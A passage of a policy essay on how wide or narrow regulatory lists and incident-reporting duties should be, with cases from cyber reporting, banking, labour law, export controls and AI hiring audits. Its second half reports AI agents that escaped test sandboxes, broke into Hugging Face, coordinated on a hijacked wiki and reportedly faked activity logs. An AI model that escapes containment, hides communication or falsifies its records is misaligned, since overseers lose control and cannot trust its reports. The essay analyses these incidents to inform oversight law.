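Senator Gary Peters, who had helped to write the law, called the proposal "overbroad" in a July letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024). He wrote that CISA expected 200,000 reports a year and doubted that it could sort and analyse them properly. CISA's total covered 11 years, so his figure was about eight times too high. His other objection, which does not depend on that figure, was that the proposed definition would make companies report temporary disruptions, when Congress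 had meant only significant ones. A definition of "incident" that is too wide can bring an agency more reports than it can handle, even if the list of companies is short.

Representative Yvette Clarke, who had sponsored the law in the House, also said CISA had gone too far, according to CyberScoop. The manufacturers' association NAM (2024) wanted CISA to collect only as much information as it could process and act on. Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large companies, asked CISA to drop the size test or limit it to companies that clearly pose a systemic risk. Large companies would benefit most from that change, but size alone is a crude way to identify firms whose failure would spread.

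CISA mainly answered that reports are useful in large numbers. One small hospital's report may reveal a flaw that attackers are about to use against hundreds of others. CISA cites research by the security company Bitsight, which found that organisations were almost five times as likely to fix a flaw quickly if the agency had issued a warning about it. That is a correlation, and CISA may tend to warn about flaws that organisations would have fixed quickly anyway. Still, a list for collecting information can reasonably be longer than a list for inspections, because inspecting a harmless company wastes an inspector's time, while a company that never has an incident adds no reports for CISA to read.

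At 25,000 reports a year, someone would still have to read about 100 every working day. CISA planned for this, and its estimate of the government's costs comes to about $5,700 per report. It also asked Congress for $116 million for the programme for the 2025 financial year, according to SecurityWeek. Congress could have paid for more analysts as an alternative to reducing the number of reports, but NAM's principle treats the agency's capacity as fixed.

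The people who write a list often do not control the enforcement budget, which makes it hard to call staff shortages a budget choice. In the EU, Parliament and the Council decided what belongs in Annex III, but each member state decides how many inspectors to pay. Budgets can also fall after the list is settled. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that by September 2026 CISA was preparing to hire about 250 people just to rebuild its core teams, while it was still finishing the rule. If there are fewer staff than the drafters expected, a workable list can become too long even though nothing has been added to it.

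CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. A law firm's alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), attributes the extra time to opposition to the broad proposal. Companies had complained that it covered too many firms, but also that it included low-impact incidents, overlapped with other reporting laws and required them to disclose sensitive details. CISA held more public meetings in June, described in Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October.

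*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, it still does not require reports from any of the 316,000 organisations, including the power companies and hospitals that almost everyone agreed it should cover.

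## What lists that are too narrow do to safety

In the example of the regulator with 50 reviews, the narrow list left out 70 of the country's 100 dangerous systems. Some of the 70 might hurt people whom the law's duties would have protected. The regulator would know little about these systems, because agencies don't keep files on products they don't regulate and nobody has to report on an unlisted system. The officials who could extend the list might therefore never learn that they should. Some firms might also redesign a product, or stop growing, to stay off the list.

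No study has yet linked the scope of an AI law to a measured amount of harm. Most of these laws are too new for such a study, and several have not started to apply. The best evidence on missed cases and on avoidance comes from banking, labour law and export controls.

### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve to supervise banking groups more strictly if they had at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, though it let the Fed apply stricter rules to groups with at least $100 billion. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had asked senators for a higher threshold in 2015, saying the bank's risk was low.

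SVB's assets then tripled, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Fed's April 2023 *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* blamed the bank's managers first, and then the Fed's supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and insist on repairs. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also found that the looser rules after 2018 had contributed. The older rules would have required SVB to keep enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022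 and 17% short in February 2023, so it would have had to act before the run. SVB would also have faced the Fed's stress tests sooner under the older rules. Under the new ones, its first test was not due until 2024.

There is a good case that the threshold was not decisive. In its review, the Fed accepted that stricter requirements might not have saved SVB. On the morning the bank closed, customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion, which would have brought the two-day total to about four-fifths of all deposits. No liquidity rule is designed around a run that fast. The Fed's 2022 stress test modeled a recession with falling interest rates, so SVB might well have passed it. Supervisors had already found many of the bank's weaknesses with their existing powers.

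The $250 billion threshold also did not stop the Fed from applying stricter rules to SVB. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, and Congress had left the rules for banks of that size to the Fed's discretion. The Fed had chosen light ones in 2019. The higher threshold probably made the failure somewhat more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

The case also shows that size tests can lag behind growth, wherever the threshold is set. The Fed measured a bank's size as an average over four quarters and then gave banks time to adjust, so a bank that tripled in size in two years could become too large for the supervision it was under. California's revenue test for AI developers has a similar lag because it is based on the previous calendar year.

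Investigators of Silicon Valley Bank's failure had a rule change with a known date, confidential accounts and the supervisors' files. Nobody could investigate an AI hiring tool in the same way today, because the EU's high-risk duties have not begun, and where a law does apply, there is usually no record of how unlisted systems perform.

### Firms with 49 employees

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. It must set up a works council, for example, and follow stricter procedures for mass dismissals. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms clustered just below the threshold. In one year's manufacturing data, roughly 400 firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50.

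The study estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP in the main estimate and 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. The study did not measure whether workers in the 49-employee firms were less safe, but it does show that a modest burden is enough to change how firms behave near a legal threshold.

Later work by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues suggests that much of the cluster comes from firms under-reporting how many staff they have. The same could happen with compute thresholds, because regulators rely on developers' own figures. The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so it would be hard to tell under-reporting from an honest mistake close to the threshold.

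There seems to be no documented case of a developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to avoid an AI law. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but Anthropic attributes this to efficient methods. It has also asked for a lower threshold, which a company trying to avoid the law would be unlikely to do.

### Chips designed to fit under an export limit

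Avoidance is well documented in semiconductors. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The limit covered only chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

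Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing score as the A100 but a lower link speed of 400. Nvidia later made the same change to its more powerful H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | October 2022 limit | October 2023 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
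| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The Commerce Department changed the limit on 17 October 2023. It removed the link-speed criterion and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that a manufacturer could not avoid the limit by spreading the same computing power over several smaller chips. For chips like Nvidia's H20, the new rule applied from a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 anyway, and that summer it said it would grant licences.

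The first limit still had some effect, because slow links make it harder to train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The Commerce Department had wanted to hold back this kind of training, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software its engineers wrote to work around the slower links.

Nvidia announced the A800 publicly, and officials still took about eleven months to close the gap. An AI developer that kept a model just under a threshold would not have to announce anything.

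### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias every year, post a summary of the audit online, and tell applicants that they use the software. The law covers software whose output is used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement.

The city's consumer protection department read that phrase narrowly in its rules. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a recruiter gives a program's score and an interview equal weight, the employer doesn't need an audit.

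In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits of hiring software. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably use no such software, some may use it in a way the rules leave out, and some may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

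An employer unsure whether the law applies also has a reason to decide that it does not, because a posted audit showing that the software rejects far more women than men could help an applicant sue.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in two years. Staff at the city's helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

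The narrow definition only partly explains the missing audits, because the city also failed to check. The two problems are hard to separate, since an inspector has to know how recruiters weigh a score before deciding whether the employer needed an audit. No one knows whether the unaudited programs discriminate more than the audited ones, and the audits were supposed to provide that evidence.

### The models that left the test

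In the summer of 2026 a similar gap appeared in the laws on frontier models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages.

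The test used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable, unreleased model. The agents found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said they had reasoned that the platform might hold the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that an outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 joined the attack.

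Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests. In its cases, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Earlier, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

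### Which laws covered the tests

| Law | Testing before release | Duty to report the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered in part | None, according to state officials |
| New York and Illinois acts | Covered in part | None, since neither act applies before January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Yes, according to two legal scholars |
| US federal law | No general AI law | None specific to AI |

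At a hearing on 10 August, a California emergency services official said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) analyses that threshold, which is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death, and nobody was hurt. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, and has several conditions.

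Whether the agents deceived OpenAI depends on what counts as deception. They got around its restrictions, but they may just have used every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local later reported that the investigators found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception.

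SB 53 also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. KQED's conclusion that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running seems too strong, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox and did not plan for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena find it hardest to meet the condition that the incident must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since the breach did limited damage and came nowhere near causing mass injury.

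SB 53 covers testing in part. It requires large developers to manage the risks of using their models internally, and the state's incident report form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. The gap was in the law's definition of an incident, which New York and Illinois adopted word for word. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the 10^26 threshold, which may also have mattered, but lowering it alone would not have made the breach reportable.

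Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. Its definition of a safety incident fit better, because it included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But SB 1047 had its own compute and cost thresholds, and OpenAI has not published compute or cost figures for the models involved.

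In the EU, the dispute is about when the law starts to apply. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written seven months before the breach, Pistillo (2025) argues that a company puts a system into service when it uses it inside its own organisation. The Act would then cover most internal use, though Pistillo calls the question open. On his reading, the Act still doesn't cover testing that comes before any such use.

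OpenAI said that an internal model it had never released was chiefly responsible for the breach. The Next Web sees a gap here, because the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models on the market. Recital 115 of the Act (in Mishcon de Reya's online copy) supports a wider reading, since it mentions incidents caused by a model's "development or use". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. An attack by unreleased models alone is an obvious example of one that might not be reportable.

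The Act is also unclear on how serious an incident must be. The code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody stole anything from the German wiki, so The Next Web doubts that either deadline applied.

US federal law did not fill the gap. CISA had spent four years writing a cyber reporting rule, but it was not yet in force. Even once in force, it would require a report from the attacked company, not from the company whose software carried out the attack.

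### How officials found out

California's officials received no mandatory report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but the public details came from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI let in. OpenAI limited those investigators, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

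Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the breach. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the blog post came before the disclosure.

Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, and Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The European Commission later said it had received an incident report but would not say when, although the Act requires reports "without undue delay". In the separate RubyGems incident, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had been in touch but had not filed a formal report.

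The AI Office, which could by then fine developers, opened its first inquiry into the breaches that autumn. It immediately ran into the question, raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), of whether the Act even covers models that escape a test. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Uuk reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

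It is unclear whether a wider reporting duty would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. An earlier report on the irregular activity in May might have led someone to question the test environment, or it might have gone unread. The narrow definitions more clearly limited what regulators and legislators knew. Months later, regulators had no count of the incidents, and legislators deciding how to respond had mainly the information the companies had chosen to give them. *Trust but Verify*, the guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as meant to generate evidence for later policy, and by that standard the law failed here.

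### OpenAI asks for a wider law

OpenAI published its request to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August and was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

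That definition fits the Hugging Face breach closely, but it fits other recent events less well. The table compares it with the duty Arnold and Llerena suggest, to report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous ability or a failure of safety or security. The middle column is an interpretation of OpenAI's wording. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub case the day before it took responsibility for the breach.

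| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's request | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state | Reportable | Reportable |
| Agents take over a dormant wiki | Not reportable | Doubtful, since nothing confidential was taken | Reportable |
| A model escapes its sandbox and posts on GitHub | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable |

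A sandbox escape that harms nobody is arguably the most useful event to hear about, because there is still time to fix the sandbox. Under SB 53's conditions, a company must report an incident only if it involved deception or showed a higher risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that the company often cannot know this until someone has investigated.

Companies complained that CISA's broad definition would bring in more reports than anyone could read. The same objection can be made to Arnold and Llerena's version, but it is weaker there because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas CISA's proposal covered about 316,000 organisations. Arnold and Llerena would also let developers report most incidents periodically and in aggregate, with short deadlines only for the worst. They warn that if a duty applies only when a company has carried out a risk assessment, the company has a reason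 to skip the assessment.

OpenAI may have requested the amendment because it had concluded that the law was inadequate. After the breach, it also had an interest in being seen to support regulation, and a duty on all developers would burden its competitors too. No such amendment appears to have become law by early December.

The breach produced pressure elsewhere too. In July, Representative Casar called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, 25 attorneys general urged Congress to put safety testing under federal oversight and give investigators direct access to companies' records. The breach was visible to everyone, like the attacks and disasters that lengthened the list of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face could detect the break-in and publish what it found, but an applicant rejected by an unaudited program in New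 York has nothing to publish, so that kind of harm is much less likely to get a narrow law widened.

On 16 November, without waiting for an amendment, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, neither of which has a list of covered models. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the breach was one of at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has ruled on these claims yet. General laws like these can cover conduct that a risk category misses, but usually only after the damage is done, and the state has to get the facts out of the company. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and he says OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions about the incidents. A report under SB 53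 would not have answered them either. According to the copy of the law on CounselStack, the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.
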